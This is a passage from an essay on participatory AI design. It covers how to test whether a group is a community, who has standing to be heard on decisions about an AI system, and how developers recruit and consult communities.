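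The brief scale has a better record. Peterson and colleagues found the four predicted parts among 293 residents of the American Midwest, almost all of them white. Bloem, Cramm and Nieboer's *Psychometric properties of the brief sense of community scale* (2025) reports the same four parts among 862 older people in Rotterdam with Dutch, Turkish, Surinamese and Moroccan backgrounds. The scale worked comparably across the four groups. The weakest part was influence, with a reliability of 0.64 in Rotterdam and 0.66 in the small Puerto Rican sample in Buckley, Kim and Burnette's *A Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Brief Sense of Community Scale* (2020). The Rotterdam residents mostly felt they belonged in their neighbourhood, but gave their lowest rating, 2.69 out of 5, to having a say in what happened there.

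Some of the scale's reliability may come from repetition. It has only two items for each part, and Stevens and colleagues point out that "I feel like a member of this neighborhood" and "I belong in this neighborhood" mean almost the same thing. People will answer two such questions alike even if the questions miss part of what membership involves.

A more serious problem for a project team is that a high score doesn't require any relationships. Only one of the eight items, "I have a good bond with others in this neighborhood", is about the respondent's own bonds with other people. Someone who loves the area but has no friends there could rate that item 1 and the other seven 5, for an average of 4.5. That is well above the threshold used in *A Mixed‐Methods Investigation of the Role of Sense of Community*, which adapted the scale for an online memory programme for older adults and treated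 an average above 3 as showing that a sense of community existed.

Particular answers are more useful than the total score. In the 24-item index, "Being a member of this community is a part of my identity" comes closest to Etzioni's condition of shared identity, and "Members of this community care about each other" comes closest to emotional investment. Community Science doesn't allow changes to the questionnaire without permission, so a team should give people all 24 items and then look at the answers to those two separately. Even the item about care records only each person's impression of the group.

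In *Structural Cohesion and Embeddedness*, the sociologists Moody and White (2003) argue that researchers should separate the togetherness people feel from the relationships they have. The two are linked, and in a dozen high-school friendship networks, a student's position helped predict how attached the student felt to the school. But the link can be weak. In the Midwestern survey, the correlation between sense of community and taking part in community activities was only 0.16, so a team that wants to know about people's relationships has to ask about them directly.

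### Counting ties

The simplest summary of the answers is network density, the share of possible pairs that are tied. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice.

In one invented group, a researcher convenes ten strangers and gets to know each of them. Of the 55 possible pairs among these 11 people, 10 are tied, so the density is 10/55, or 0.18. When the researcher leaves, none of the 45 remaining pairs are tied, so the density falls to zero. A second invented group is a support group of ten people with no organiser. Of its 45 possible pairs, 27 named each other, so the density is 0.60 and each member has a mutual tie with 5.4 others on average.

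The drop from 0.18 to zero is a reason to leave project staff out of the count from the start. Otherwise, ties to a researcher can make a group of strangers look slightly connected.

Density does not reveal how the ties are arranged. Moody and White point out that moving a single tie can cut a group in two without changing the number of ties, and that a group whose members are connected only through a charismatic leader is fragile. The support group's 27 ties could be arranged in very different ways:

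- Everyone has five or six ties. No single departure can then split the group.
- Seven people are all tied to one another, and so are four people, with one person belonging to both circles. If that person leaves, the group splits into six and three.
- Eight people have 27 of the 28 possible ties among them, and the other two members have none.

A group of ten people can have a density of 0.60, meaning that 60% of the possible ties exist, whether everyone has five or six ties, a single person joins two circles, or the group is already disconnected. Moody and White propose a different measure, structural cohesion, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would disconnect the group. It is at least two in the first case, one in the second, and zero in the third. For ten people, a team can see these differences by drawing the ties on paper.

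Density also falls as groups grow, because the number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of people anyone can care about. If each person in a village of 500 has mutual ties with 20 others, there are 5,000 ties among 124,750 possible pairs, a density of 0.04. That is far below the support group's 0.60, yet each villager has almost four times as many ties as a member of the support group. A team should compare densities only between groups of similar size, and should also report the average number of ties per person.

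Missing answers also matter more than in an ordinary survey. If two of the ten support group members don't reply, the team loses a fifth of the people but more than a third of the possible ties, because it can check only 28 of the 45 pairs.

None of these measures has a natural cut-off above which a group counts as a community. Community Science explains how to add up the 24 answers but gives no pass mark. *The Association of Individual and Neighborhood Social Cohesion, Stressors, and Crime*, a study of smoking among African-American women in subsidised housing, divided scores on the 12-item index into low, medium and high thirds. This is a sensible way to compare neighbourhoods within a study, but about a third of the scores will be "high" even if everyone in the sample is isolated. A team that sets its own threshold should do so before collecting answers, so that it can't choose one to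 suit the people it has already recruited.

A group with no shared identity, such as the hospital ward team, could also have a dense network, so the procedure begins by asking people which groups they identify with.

### Two online forums

*My Boyfriend is AI* studies a Reddit forum for people with AI companions. The forum had more than 27,000 members when researchers collected its 1,506 top-ranked posts, dating from December 2024 to August 2025. The paper sorts the posts into six themes. Community support and bonding accounts for 11.62% of the posts, and 35% of the posts in that theme dealt with collective identity, which is about 62 posts, or 4% of the total. The paper describes the 35% as a share of "all discussions", which could be misread as a third of the forum's conversation. Members posted more often about pictures of themselves with their companions, or about using ChatGPT, than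 about the forum's identity.

Other evidence points to a shared identity, though. One member wrote that if everyone like them gathered in one place, they would be "a city's worth" of people. The forum also has its own norms. Moderators ban debates about whether AI is sentient and require posts outside certain threads to be at least 95% human-written. The forum existed before the researchers arrived and did not depend on them, so it also passes that part of the test.

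It is harder to tell whether the members care about one another. The researchers used a language model to classify the posts, and it labelled 28.5% as seeking validation from the community and 18.6% as offering help. When they repeated the classification with another model, the two models' labels agreed only moderately. The percentages also don't show whether the same people keep helping one another. Much of the strongest feeling in the posts is for the AI companions, especially grief when a software update changed them.

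Newcomers often said they had read the forum for a long time before posting. Someone who reads silently for months may become fond of people who don't know they exist, but that tie isn't mutual. To finish the test, a researcher would have to identify members who repeatedly reply to each other and then ask them whom they care about. A core of regulars might well pass, but the full group of 27,000 members almost certainly would not.

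House086 is China's largest online forum for people with lymphoma (a blood cancer) and their carers. It dates from 2011 and has more than 166,000 registered members and three million threads. Feng He's *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) examines what happened when members brought AI into their discussions. In one thread, a chatbot's alarming interpretation of some medical reports had frightened a patient. Other members checked the reports, reassured the patient and offered practical suggestions. Only one briefly mentioned that the AI might have misread the reports.

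In the 337 cases in the final sample, members often responded to the person's medical or emotional needs and ignored the AI. Many people also keep returning to the forum after their own crisis has passed, and their experience helps others. This is hard to explain unless they care about people with lymphoma.

Care for people with lymphoma is different from care between particular members. A patient who gets help in her first month may help a newcomer two years later, after the person who helped her has stopped visiting. This care is passed on rather than returned, and Etzioni's definition excludes groups held together only by care of this kind. Feng He's study doesn't show how common this is, because it records each thread's collective response and doesn't track pairs of members across threads. It also covers only threads that mention AI.

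Members who have visited the House086 forum for years have had time to form mutual ties. A developer who wanted to consult the forum about a medical chatbot could test a group of these regulars and call them a community if they passed. The developer could accurately call everyone else "users of the forum".

### Nations, languages and scale

In his 1983 book *Imagined Communities*, Benedict Anderson, a scholar of nationalism, called nations "imagined" because most members of even the smallest nation will never meet, yet each thinks of the others as fellows. He did not mean that nations are fake. He thought they became possible largely because of printing, since people who read a newspaper in their own language knew that thousands of strangers were reading it too.

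The same applies to large language groups. Many speakers of a language would name it as part of who they are, and the language existed before any AI project and will outlast the project. But if each of ten million speakers had mutual ties with 150 others, the density of ties would be only 0.000015, and nobody could collect all the answers needed to measure it.

Singh (2023) argues in *All (Cautiously) Hail—and Scale—Community!* that the emotional bonds of community can nevertheless work at this scale. Singh is replying to the political scientist Jenna Bednar, who thinks the benefits of community are necessarily local. Singh argues that national solidarity makes people willing to work for one another's welfare. Bonds formed during the Second World War helped bring about Britain's National Health Service, and in India a strong and inclusive regional identity led to more progressive social policies.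 National loyalty also encourages people to pay taxes and volunteer for military service.

An earlier study by Singh examines solidarity and welfare in Kerala, the Indian state whose residents research on AI-generated images used as an example of a community. Those residents may therefore share much more than a place of residence. Historical cases like Kerala and wartime Britain can't isolate the effect of solidarity, since the war changed much else in Britain besides how people felt about one another. But they make it hard to dismiss feelings for distant compatriots as empty.

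Such goodwill makes people willing to help, but it still matters whether they know each other, partly because they learn through personal ties who needs help and why. A Welsh speaker in Cardiff may wish all other Welsh speakers well and have no idea that a speech recognition system can't understand farmers in the north-west. The farmers' friends and relatives would soon hear about it.

When people don't know their fellow members, they also have to rely on an idea of the typical member. Singh warns that every community has outsiders, and that within a nation the more "prototypical" members rank above others. Someone asked to speak about Welsh speakers may think of people who grew up with the language and forget a nurse from Manila who learned it at work. This can happen in a village too, but people there are more likely to know the nurse.

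A group somewhat larger than a village can still meet the emotional condition if its members' circles overlap enough. Moody and White measure cohesion by the number of separate routes that connect people, so their measure applies to groups of any size, though they accept that large groups can't be as dense as small ones. The measure shows whether a group would stay connected if some members left, but not whether its members care about each other, which becomes less likely the longer the route between them. Across a group of millions, only a shared identity and a general goodwill towards strangers remain. A team working on a language can still test whether a particular choir, congregation or writers' circle is a community, and call the whole population "speakers of the language".

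### People harmed by the same system

Suppose a fraud-detection program wrongly stops the benefits of 400 people across a country. Each person gets the same letter, but none of them know each other. They are not a community in the narrow sense. The program created the category they belong to, and they don't know the group exists, so they can't name it as their own. A researcher couldn't give them one of the questionnaires, because there is no community name to put in the questions.

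That could change if, after a newspaper reports on the errors, thirty of the 400 start a message group to compare their letters. A year later, they may be going to one another's appeal hearings and looking after one another's children. They would then have a shared history and might pass if a researcher repeated the test. The other 370 would not have become members merely by receiving the same letter, so the thirty could not describe themselves as the whole community of people the program had harmed. All 400 would still have a claim to be heard because of what the program did to them, whether or not they had met.

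## Deciding who has a claim to be heard, and on what

Standing is a recognised claim to be heard on a particular question. The 400 strangers whose benefits a program wrongly stopped have standing even though they are not a community, so belonging to a community is only one ground for it. People can also have standing because a decision affects them, they have expertise, or they have power over the outcome.

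One person can have several grounds for a claim to be heard. A deaf engineer who manages a sign-language translation product may belong to a deaf community, use the product, understand how it works and decide when it goes on sale. But most people have a claim on only some questions about a system. A project team should therefore ask who has a claim on each decision, instead of drawing up one list for the whole project.

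### Belonging to the community

The best argument for giving a say to those who belong to a community, rather than to everyone affected, comes from political philosophy. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz imagines the Navajo Nation choosing whether its elementary schools should teach in Navajo or only in English. The choice affects the profits of textbook sellers and the job prospects of English teachers, but Stilz thinks the Navajo Nation alone should make it.

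Stilz supports this with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. She ought to be kind to those she turns down, but she doesn't owe them a say. Stilz thinks organisations have similar rights. Harvard University rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and academic staff combined. If the applicants had been able to vote on admissions, Harvard would probably have had to let them in.

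Stilz thinks belonging carries this authority because people govern themselves when the decisions they live under reflect their shared values and priorities. They don't have to agree with every decision. Stilz often disagrees with colleagues about whom to hire, but would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even to appoint the candidate Stilz preferred. Similarly, suppose members of a deaf association agreed on how a signing avatar should look, but the developer instead used a design that one member had argued for. That member could still reasonably object.

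Justice limits what a group may decide alone. Harvard can choose its students but can't reject applicants because of their race. Parents can choose piano lessons for a child but can't leave the child uneducated.

### Being affected by the decision

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law and credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Many of its current defenders also apply it to companies and charities, which matters here because companies build most AI systems.

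The philosopher Robert Goodin is one of the principle's best-known defenders. People usually vote with those who live near them, but his *Proximity Principle, Adieu* argues that nearness mattered only because neighbours used to deal with one another more often than with outsiders, on more matters, more deeply and more predictably. Now that people's actions reach much further, he thinks those features of their dealings should determine who has a vote, wherever they live. By this reasoning, a job applicant in Manila has a claim against a company in California whose software rejects her.

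It is hard to say whom a decision will affect before anyone has made it. Suppose a benefits office is deciding which claims to check for fraud. Checking claims above £800 a month would affect 4,000 households, and checking those above £500 would affect 9,000. To invite only the households its decision affects, the office would have to make the decision first.

Goodin used this kind of circularity in a 2007 article to argue for including everyone a decision might possibly affect. That could mean almost everybody, since an office could always have considered other options. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends a narrower version covering only the people the decision actually affects. A project team can take a middle course by inviting everyone who would be affected by any option under serious consideration, which here means all 9,000 households. It should also let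 other people argue that an option is missing.

Some of these households are subject to the rule, because the office can demand their bank statements. Others are only affected by it, such as a landlord whose tenant can't pay the rent. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating people who are subject to a law as a subset of those it affects. The landlord would then still have a claim, though presumably a weaker one than the tenant's.

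Goodin discusses whether people with more at stake should have more votes. An elected parliament deals with so many matters that people's stakes roughly even out, which justifies giving each person one vote. But on a special-purpose body such as a water board, some people may have more at stake in every decision. A consultation about a single AI system resembles a water board, so the team has a reason to give more weight to those with most at stake. People may exaggerate if the team asks them how much they have at stake, so it needs independent evidence, such as records of whose payments the system stopped.

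In *Participatory AI*, the researcher Meg Young argues for starting with the people a system is most likely to harm. They don't represent the whole public, but they can identify specific faults, and correcting those faults protects others too. A random sample of the public gives a wider range of views but may dilute the concerns of those most at risk.

People can have a claim to be heard without having a claim to a vote. Stilz gives the example of factories in Peru whose pollution blows into Bolivia. If the two countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians who wanted to keep their jobs could outvote 10 million Bolivians. A commission that represented the Bolivians' interests and let them appeal might protect them better. Benefit claimants are in a similar position, since taxpayers who don't claim benefits outnumber them. A right to contest the system's decisions could help them more than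 a vote in a national poll.

Some philosophers doubt that AI needs this much participation. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) discuss Johannes Himmelreich's objection that broad participation is slow and expensive and may lead to worse decisions. Himmelreich thinks these drawbacks need a justification, such as the presence of coercion, and that AI adds no new coercion to society. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer avoid AI in medicine, finance and the courts, so society forces them to live under it. This stretches the meaning of "coercion", but the disagreement hardly matters for a benefits office, because Himmelreich accepts that AI can be coercive where an institution already coerces people, as governments and courts do.

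### Having expertise

The best argument for giving experts standing of their own is that some faults are invisible to the people they harm. When a model rejects a family's application, the family can't tell whether the model rejects rural families twice as often as urban ones, but a statistician with access to the records can.

*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024), a study from an Indian legal think tank and a research centre at IIT Madras, proposes an "hourglass" model. Many people take part at the beginning, when the team defines the problem, and again near the end. Technical experts do most of the work in between, because teaching everyone else enough to contribute would take too many resources. The idea comes from research on writing constitutions, where a closed assembly drafts the text between two periods of public debate.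 Jauhar and colleagues allow exceptions, for example when non-experts notice a problem in how developers turn raw records into model inputs.

The technical stage also includes choices about values. Suppose a model assesses 10,000 benefit applications. With a strict cut-off, it wrongly refuses 300 eligible families and wrongly pays 200 ineligible ones. With a lenient cut-off, it wrongly refuses 100 and wrongly pays 450. The lenient cut-off therefore leads to 200 fewer wrongful refusals but 250 more mistaken payments. A statistician can produce these figures but has no special authority to decide whether the trade-off is worth it. If only experts help set the cut-off, they will make that judgement by default.

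Expertise can come from outside universities. Jauhar and colleagues mention *machizukuri*, a Japanese approach to town planning that treats residents as experts on the places where they live. A welfare adviser who has helped claimants fill in many forms may know better than a statistician why eligible people leave a question blank.

### Having power over the outcome

A consultation achieves little if nobody present can change the system. The official who will sign the contract and the manager who can delay the launch need to hear the objections in person. They may also have to answer for the result in court or in parliament, which gives them a fair claim to explain what they can and can't do.

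Someone's power is a reason to include them in the discussion, but not to agree with them. When Jauhar and colleagues consider who should take part at which stage, they rank power last, after urgency and expertise. They expect powerful people to get involved anyway.

Power also differs from the other grounds because a project can give it to people who lack it. Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation empowers people only if they have real control, including the ability to refuse a system before anyone builds it. They recommend regulation, outside audits and new forms of ownership, since a developer who grants influence voluntarily can take it back.

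### Ranking stakeholders by salience

A team may find that more people have standing than it has time to hear. A well-known model from management research ranks them by salience, the priority that managers give to a stakeholder's claims. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, base it on three attributes:

- *Power* is the ability to impose one's will on someone else.
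- *Legitimacy* means that others accept the stakeholder's influence as justified.
- *Urgency* means that the claim needs a quick response.

A stakeholder can have one, two or all three of these attributes, which makes seven possible types. Mitchell and colleagues predict low salience for stakeholders with one attribute, moderate salience for those with two and high salience for those with all three.

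The model describes whom managers notice, which can be very different from who deserves a hearing. Suppose a benefits office has wrongly refused a woman whose rent is due on Friday. Her claim is legitimate and urgent, but she has no power. That same day, a hacker threatens to publish the office's files unless it pays a ransom. The hacker has power and an urgent demand, but no legitimacy. Each has two attributes, so the model predicts moderate salience for both.

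Jauhar and colleagues adapt these criteria to AI by adding a fourth, harm, taken from earlier research on AI projects. It measures how badly a project could damage someone's interests. The woman now meets three of the four criteria and the hacker only two, so the ranking comes closer to a moral judgement.

For software that predicts whether people awaiting trial will commit crimes, the important stakeholders under these criteria include groups that can represent the defendants, the judicial officers who would use the software, and experts who can assess its predictions. For a tool to help general pathologists diagnose cancer where specialists are scarce, they include the doctors and data scientists, but also the patients, whom a wrong result could kill.

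Jauhar and colleagues acknowledge that these classifications are subjective and that project managers usually make them. The criteria also leave out whether someone belongs to the community. A community and a judge could both qualify through legitimacy, and the team couldn't tell from the ranking which of them to ask about how the community is portrayed. Salience can help a team divide its time among people who have standing, but only after the team has worked out who they are.

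### The argument for the narrow definition

If so many people without a community have standing, it may seem unnecessary to ask which groups are communities at all. The argument for asking has three steps:

1. Some questions about an AI system concern what a group is and how the system should show it.
2. Only a group with a shared identity and mutual concern can answer these questions as a group.
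3. Therefore, on these questions, a list of stakeholders cannot stand in for the group.

In the case of the braille notetakers, an expert in assistive technology could say which kind of keyboard is more common, but not which picture blind people want the public to see. Few questions are purely about what a community wants, though. Someone shopping for a notetaker might rely on the picture and order the wrong device, so the team would have to separate the question of which devices exist from the question of which one should represent blind people.

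Sometimes nobody needs a common answer. Stilz points out that a diner has more autonomy when she chooses her own meal than when her friends vote on what she will eat. If a chatbot can ask each deaf user which words to use about them, it doesn't need a deaf community to choose for everyone. But when a person asks an image generator for "a deaf family at dinner" without giving other details, the system has to choose how to depict the family. A common answer is useful for defaults like this, which other people will see.

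The claim that only a close group can answer as a group has much truth in it. If six of ten strangers prefer one picture and four prefer another, the team learns how ten opinions divide. Members of a community can then ask why the four object and look for a picture everyone can accept. The six have a reason to listen because members care about one another.

Even so, the word "only" makes the claim too strong. The Navajo Nation has roughly 400,000 enrolled members, far too many to be linked by personal ties, but it has an elected government that can answer for it. Stilz thinks a people forms when its members cooperate through shared institutions and come to value doing so. Stilz doesn't require them to start with a common language or culture, or to be fond of one another.

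Saunders (2012) gives another reason for doubt in *Defining the demos*, arguing that democratic procedures are for agents and that not everyone with interests is an agent. A baby, for example, has interests but can't vote. The same distinction applies to groups. A village may have many close friendships but be unable to answer a developer's question, because it has never held a meeting and nobody knows how it would reach a decision.

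A group needs a shared identity and a way of reaching decisions that its members accept before it can answer a question about its identity. A small group can largely meet these needs through its members' concern for one another, without formal rules, but a large group needs institutions.

The conclusion still follows from the weaker premise. A panel of patients, clinicians and ethicists has no common identity for an image generator to show, and other patients haven't accepted its decisions as theirs. But under that premise, nations and large associations with working institutions can answer too, not just communities in the narrow sense. For a group with neither close ties nor institutions, a well-chosen sample of members may be the best evidence available, provided the team reports their answers as individual opinions.

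Outsiders can still have a claim over harm, cost or safety. Suppose a close religious community wants a health chatbot to describe its herbal remedy as sacred and safe. The members have the best claim to explain what the remedy means to them. But if it contains lead, a toxicologist has a claim to be heard on its safety, and so do outsiders who might take it on the chatbot's advice. The members' children have a claim too, even if every adult in the community agrees. If a public hospital pays for the chatbot, taxpayers also have some claim over the cost.

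Claims based on membership and claims based on being affected can coexist. Mark Warren, who defends the all-affected principle in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, says that it does not replace the ties of membership. People outside the group can still have a claim to be heard when a decision affects them.

### Objections to relying on communities

In *The Ideal of Community and the Politics of Difference*, Iris Marion Young argued that the ideal of community suppresses difference. She wrote that people who long for community want to understand one another completely. Since nobody can, they come to see differences as a threat and push out those who don't fit. She had seen feminist groups seek closeness and distrust conflict, which limited what they could achieve politically. She preferred the ideal of a city, where strangers live side by side without having to become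 alike.

One reply is that the narrow definition describes certain groups without recommending them for everyone, and that Etzioni's version leaves room for dissent. But a developer who wants one answer from each community gives its leaders a reason to hide disagreement. For instance, a congregation might approve a picture of women in traditional dress because the women who dislike it stayed quiet. The developer can reduce this risk by asking for minority views as well and accepting that a group may not have a single answer.

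Young did not want people to ignore their differences and act only as citizens. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of a later book, she examines a model of public debate in which people set aside their particular loyalties to look for what they have in common. Ferguson (2026), in *Justice and the politics of identity*, reads her as moving away from defining groups by identity and towards structural injustice, the disadvantages that laws, markets and institutions produce together. On this view, wheelchair users share a claim because stairs keep them out of buildings, whether or not they feel connected to one another.

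This is a strong argument for giving more weight to who is affected than to who belongs to a group when the decision is about welfare, hiring or policing. It helps less in deciding how to portray a group, because people who face the same barriers may want to be seen in very different ways.

Miranda Joseph's *Against the Romance of Community* (2002) criticises the belief that community is a refuge from capitalism. Drawing partly on research at a gay and lesbian theatre in San Francisco, Joseph argues that communities take shape through what people make, buy and fund, and that they help capitalism function. The argument fits Ottobock's image library fairly well, since its contributors were the company's customers. It also applies to charities that depend on grants for representing a community, because they have a financial reason to present it as united.

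The narrow definition answers part of this criticism because a team can test whether a group meets it. A company that calls its customers a community would have to show that they know and care about one another. But a group can pass the test and still serve mainly to advertise a product, so a team should also disclose who is paying whom and find out whether the group could afford to say no.

The narrow definition doesn't disadvantage isolated people on questions of harm, but it does on questions of identity. A deaf woman who lives far from any signing club also has to live with how an image generator shows deaf people, but no community will ask for her opinion. She can't speak for a group she has never met, but she can object to a picture that misrepresents her. The developer needs to give individuals a way to complain, and to take their complaints seriously even when a community has approved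 the picture.

Dissenting members have met the group but disagree with it. Some accept the way it makes decisions, as Stilz accepts the hiring procedure, and can tolerate losing. Others reject the procedure itself. Stilz thinks a state may sometimes coerce such people, because neighbours need common laws on property and contracts. That justification rarely applies to AI. An image generator can show both styles of worship in a divided church, even if the two factions have to share a building. A developer therefore has less excuse than a government for imposing the majority's answer on everyone. Dissenters also keep any claim that comes from being affected by the system, and on safety a single member may be right when all the others are wrong.

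### People whom both definitions tend to miss

Some people help to make AI systems without ever dealing with the developers, such as those whose old blog posts are in the training data. The wide definition of a stakeholder includes them because they affect the system, but a team that lists users, officials and experts is unlikely to think of them. They are also mostly strangers to one another, so they aren't a community.

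Ajmani and colleagues call such people secondary stakeholders, meaning that they influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. The team interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and described three typical figures.

The *reluctant data contributor* would withdraw if given the choice. One interviewee, called Sabrina in the study, was a volunteer moderator on a platform whose content trains language models. She could either accept this or leave the people she moderated for, who meant a lot to her. She might well have belonged to a community in the narrow sense, but membership gave her no say over the models.

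The *activist* often begins as a worker. Fiona, a refugee, moderated content for a company without realising her work was training an AI system. She had to watch violent videos from the war in her home country and had nobody to talk to about them. She later set up a support group for other moderators. Katie labelled data online until a task involving photographs of border crossings made her wonder what the labels were for. She became a data rights campaigner.

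The *well-intentioned practitioner* tries to involve others but can't reach them all. Maddie trained models on public datasets and wrote articles to inform the people whose data she used. This felt hollow to her because she couldn't know whether any of them would read the articles. Sean, who was developing farming tools, had an easier task because he could visit the farmers. When they worried that AI would disrupt their way of working, he asked agricultural advisers to mediate.

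Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people with complaints are probably easier to find. Twelve interviews can't show how many contributors are reluctant, but they do show that someone can do essential work on a system and suffer for it without anyone counting them as a stakeholder.

Contributing to something may by itself give people a claim to be heard on it. Fung and Gray describe an argument from the philosopher Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but couldn't vote because she wasn't a citizen. She thinks she deserved a say because she helped to sustain the country's shared arrangements, not simply because the result affected her. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about AI, that people produce data together and should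 govern it together.

Fiona's work gives her a strong claim to be heard on moderators' working conditions and on what companies do with the labels moderators produce, but it doesn't obviously give her a say in every later use of the model.

### Five decisions about one system

Suppose a government department wants a model to predict which applicants qualify for housing benefit. Different people will have the best claim to be heard on different decisions. A statistician should have a lot of influence over how the department tests the model, but no more than other citizens over whether to use it. A Traveller community, whose members may live in caravans and move between sites, has a special claim to be heard on how the application form describes Traveller families, but not on how the model treats everyone else.

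The table gives the main reason for each decision. Being heard does not mean making the final decision, and a community would also need to authorise whoever speaks for it.

| Decision | Main ground of standing | Who must be heard | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether to use a model at all** | Being affected | Current and likely future claimants, their dependants, and the caseworkers whose jobs would change | They will live or work under the system and may prefer to refuse it |
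| **How the form describes Traveller families** | Belonging | Traveller communities, including members who disagree with the majority | The question is partly about who they are, and officials may misunderstand how they live |
| **How many eligible families the model may wrongly refuse** | Being affected | Claimants first, then taxpayers through their elected representatives | Wrongly refused families may lose their homes, while taxpayers bear the cost of mistaken payments |
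| **Whether the model's predictions are accurate** | Expertise | Statisticians, benefits lawyers and experienced welfare advisers | They can find errors that no single claimant could detect |
| **Who can overrule the model or switch it off** | Power over the outcome, and being affected | The responsible minister, senior officials, caseworkers and claimants who have appealed | Officials must be able to act on an objection, and claimants know where appeals fail |

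## Choosing who speaks for a community

A community with a claim to be heard still needs a way to give an answer, and adding up its members' opinions does not always produce one. Suppose three members of a disability association are choosing pictures for an AI dataset. They agree to include a picture only if it is both accurate and respectful, and each applies that rule to the same photograph.

| | Is it accurate? | Is it respectful? | Should it go in? |
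|---|---|---|---|
| **Amina** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Carol** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent. Ben, for example, thinks the photograph is accurate but disrespectful, so he votes to leave it out. But the group votes two to one that the photograph is accurate, two to one that it is respectful, and two to one to leave it out. Nobody who accepts the rule could consistently hold all three views.

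Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it extends beyond majority voting. When the answer to one question depends on the answers to others, a procedure can't guarantee consistent group answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

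The three members can resolve this by giving up one of these requirements. They could vote only on accuracy and respect and then apply their rule to the results, which would include the photograph, or they could vote only on whether to include it, which would leave it out. A developer who sends out a questionnaire and counts the replies may therefore be choosing the group's answer without realising it. The members could also talk to one another. If Ben explains that he dislikes how the camera looks down on the person, they might find a better photograph.

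If a developer only wants to know which of two pictures more members of a community prefer, counting is enough. But a judgement about good representation usually rests on several reasons, and the developer needs to know who in the community has the authority to decide how to combine them.

### Individuals, organisations and self-led groups

A developer can recruit individuals, go through an organisation, or work with a group that runs its own projects. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects found their participants. Many projects used more than one method. Of the 37, 22 recruited through organisations, 17 through channels such as social media, radio and posters, 10 through personal networks, and 6 at events. Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects, and participants did so in only five.

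The figure of 22 overstates how often researchers worked with a community's own organisation, because the category also includes universities, employers and crowdsourcing platforms, which pay people for small online tasks. Kim and colleagues picked projects to illustrate a variety of methods, so their counts can't show what is typical of the field. In 20 of the 37 projects, the researchers did not document how they had recruited at least one group, which makes it hard to judge whom the participants could speak for.

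Recruiting individuals reaches people who belong to no organisation. It can also serve an existing group, as when workers in one of the projects pooled their data for their own campaign about pay set by an algorithm. But individual volunteers speak only for themselves, so the developer has to combine their answers and faces the discursive dilemma without a procedure the group has accepted.

Queer in AI is a self-led volunteer organisation of queer people who work or study in AI, with about 870 members in more than 47 countries. It had a president and officers for its first two years, according to *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), which some of its organisers wrote. It then dropped these posts because the organisers thought that no small group could represent people as varied as queer people are, and because prominent queer activists often face harassment. Volunteers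 now do most of their planning on Slack, in the same channel where members introduce themselves and chat. Only four of the 49 active channels are private, so almost anyone who sees a discussion can join in the work.

Queer in AI's members set its agenda from their own experiences. For example, a discussion of how conferences ask about gender on registration forms led to a guide to running inclusive conferences, which members revised until a broad group of contributors agreed on it. In 2022, the organisers of a language-technology conference in Abu Dhabi asked Queer in AI to approve their safety measures. It refused, partly because approving them would have meant speaking for the whole queer community.

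Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this model. Some hierarchy remains, because experienced "core organisers" and paid administrators have more influence than other members, and newcomers may struggle to see how the group makes decisions. Members need good English, internet access and time for unpaid work. In 2022, companies provided $78,000 of the group's roughly $97,000 income. The group has turned down some sponsors on ethical grounds, and in 2021 it dropped Google, which cost it $20,000 a year.

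A self-led group gives a developer good evidence of what its members care about, since nobody outside it chose the topics. But if the developer needs someone to approve a dataset, there may be no one in the group with the authority to do so. Queer in AI's members also have professional knowledge of AI, so they can spot problems and propose technical remedies much more easily. Few of the groups that AI systems portray badly have this knowledge, and many will need an organisation to do some of this work for them.

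### What goes wrong in recruitment

Researchers rarely publish their failed attempts to find participants, so Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers. All five relied heavily on personal networks. Contacting strangers often failed. One interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a collaboration.

Another interviewee suggested that some organisations don't reply because they distrust researchers, and that people judge a researcher by what the university has done to their community. An unexpected offer of payment can also look like a marketing scheme. This interviewee still kept contacting strangers, because relying on friends meant hearing from the same people with the same interests.

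Money and time also affect who takes part. An organisation needs payment for coordinating a project as well as for its members' time, and funders seldom pay to maintain a system after the research ends. One researcher left out a relevant group because including it might have added years to the study, partly because of the ethical approvals. The researcher later regretted this and thought that even a small, biased sample of the group would have been better than none.

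A partner's enthusiasm may not be enough to keep a collaboration going. One broke down just before launch, although the nonprofit's chief executive had been keen at the start. The researcher thought involving the nonprofit's staff in more of the technical meetings might have prevented this. Three of the five interviewees said their partners no longer used the algorithms they had received.

Kim and colleagues already knew of the people they interviewed, and five cases can't show how common these failures are. But Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, heard similar complaints from the other side when they interviewed 16 people from nonprofits, international organisations and government services about 14 AI projects. Some of the projects were still in progress, and only two had been deployed. The interviewees had put a lot of work and knowledge into the projects, but the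 priorities of funders and technical teams often displaced their own goals. They wanted to share leadership from the beginning, when a project could still change direction.

### Three organisations in Kenya and the United States

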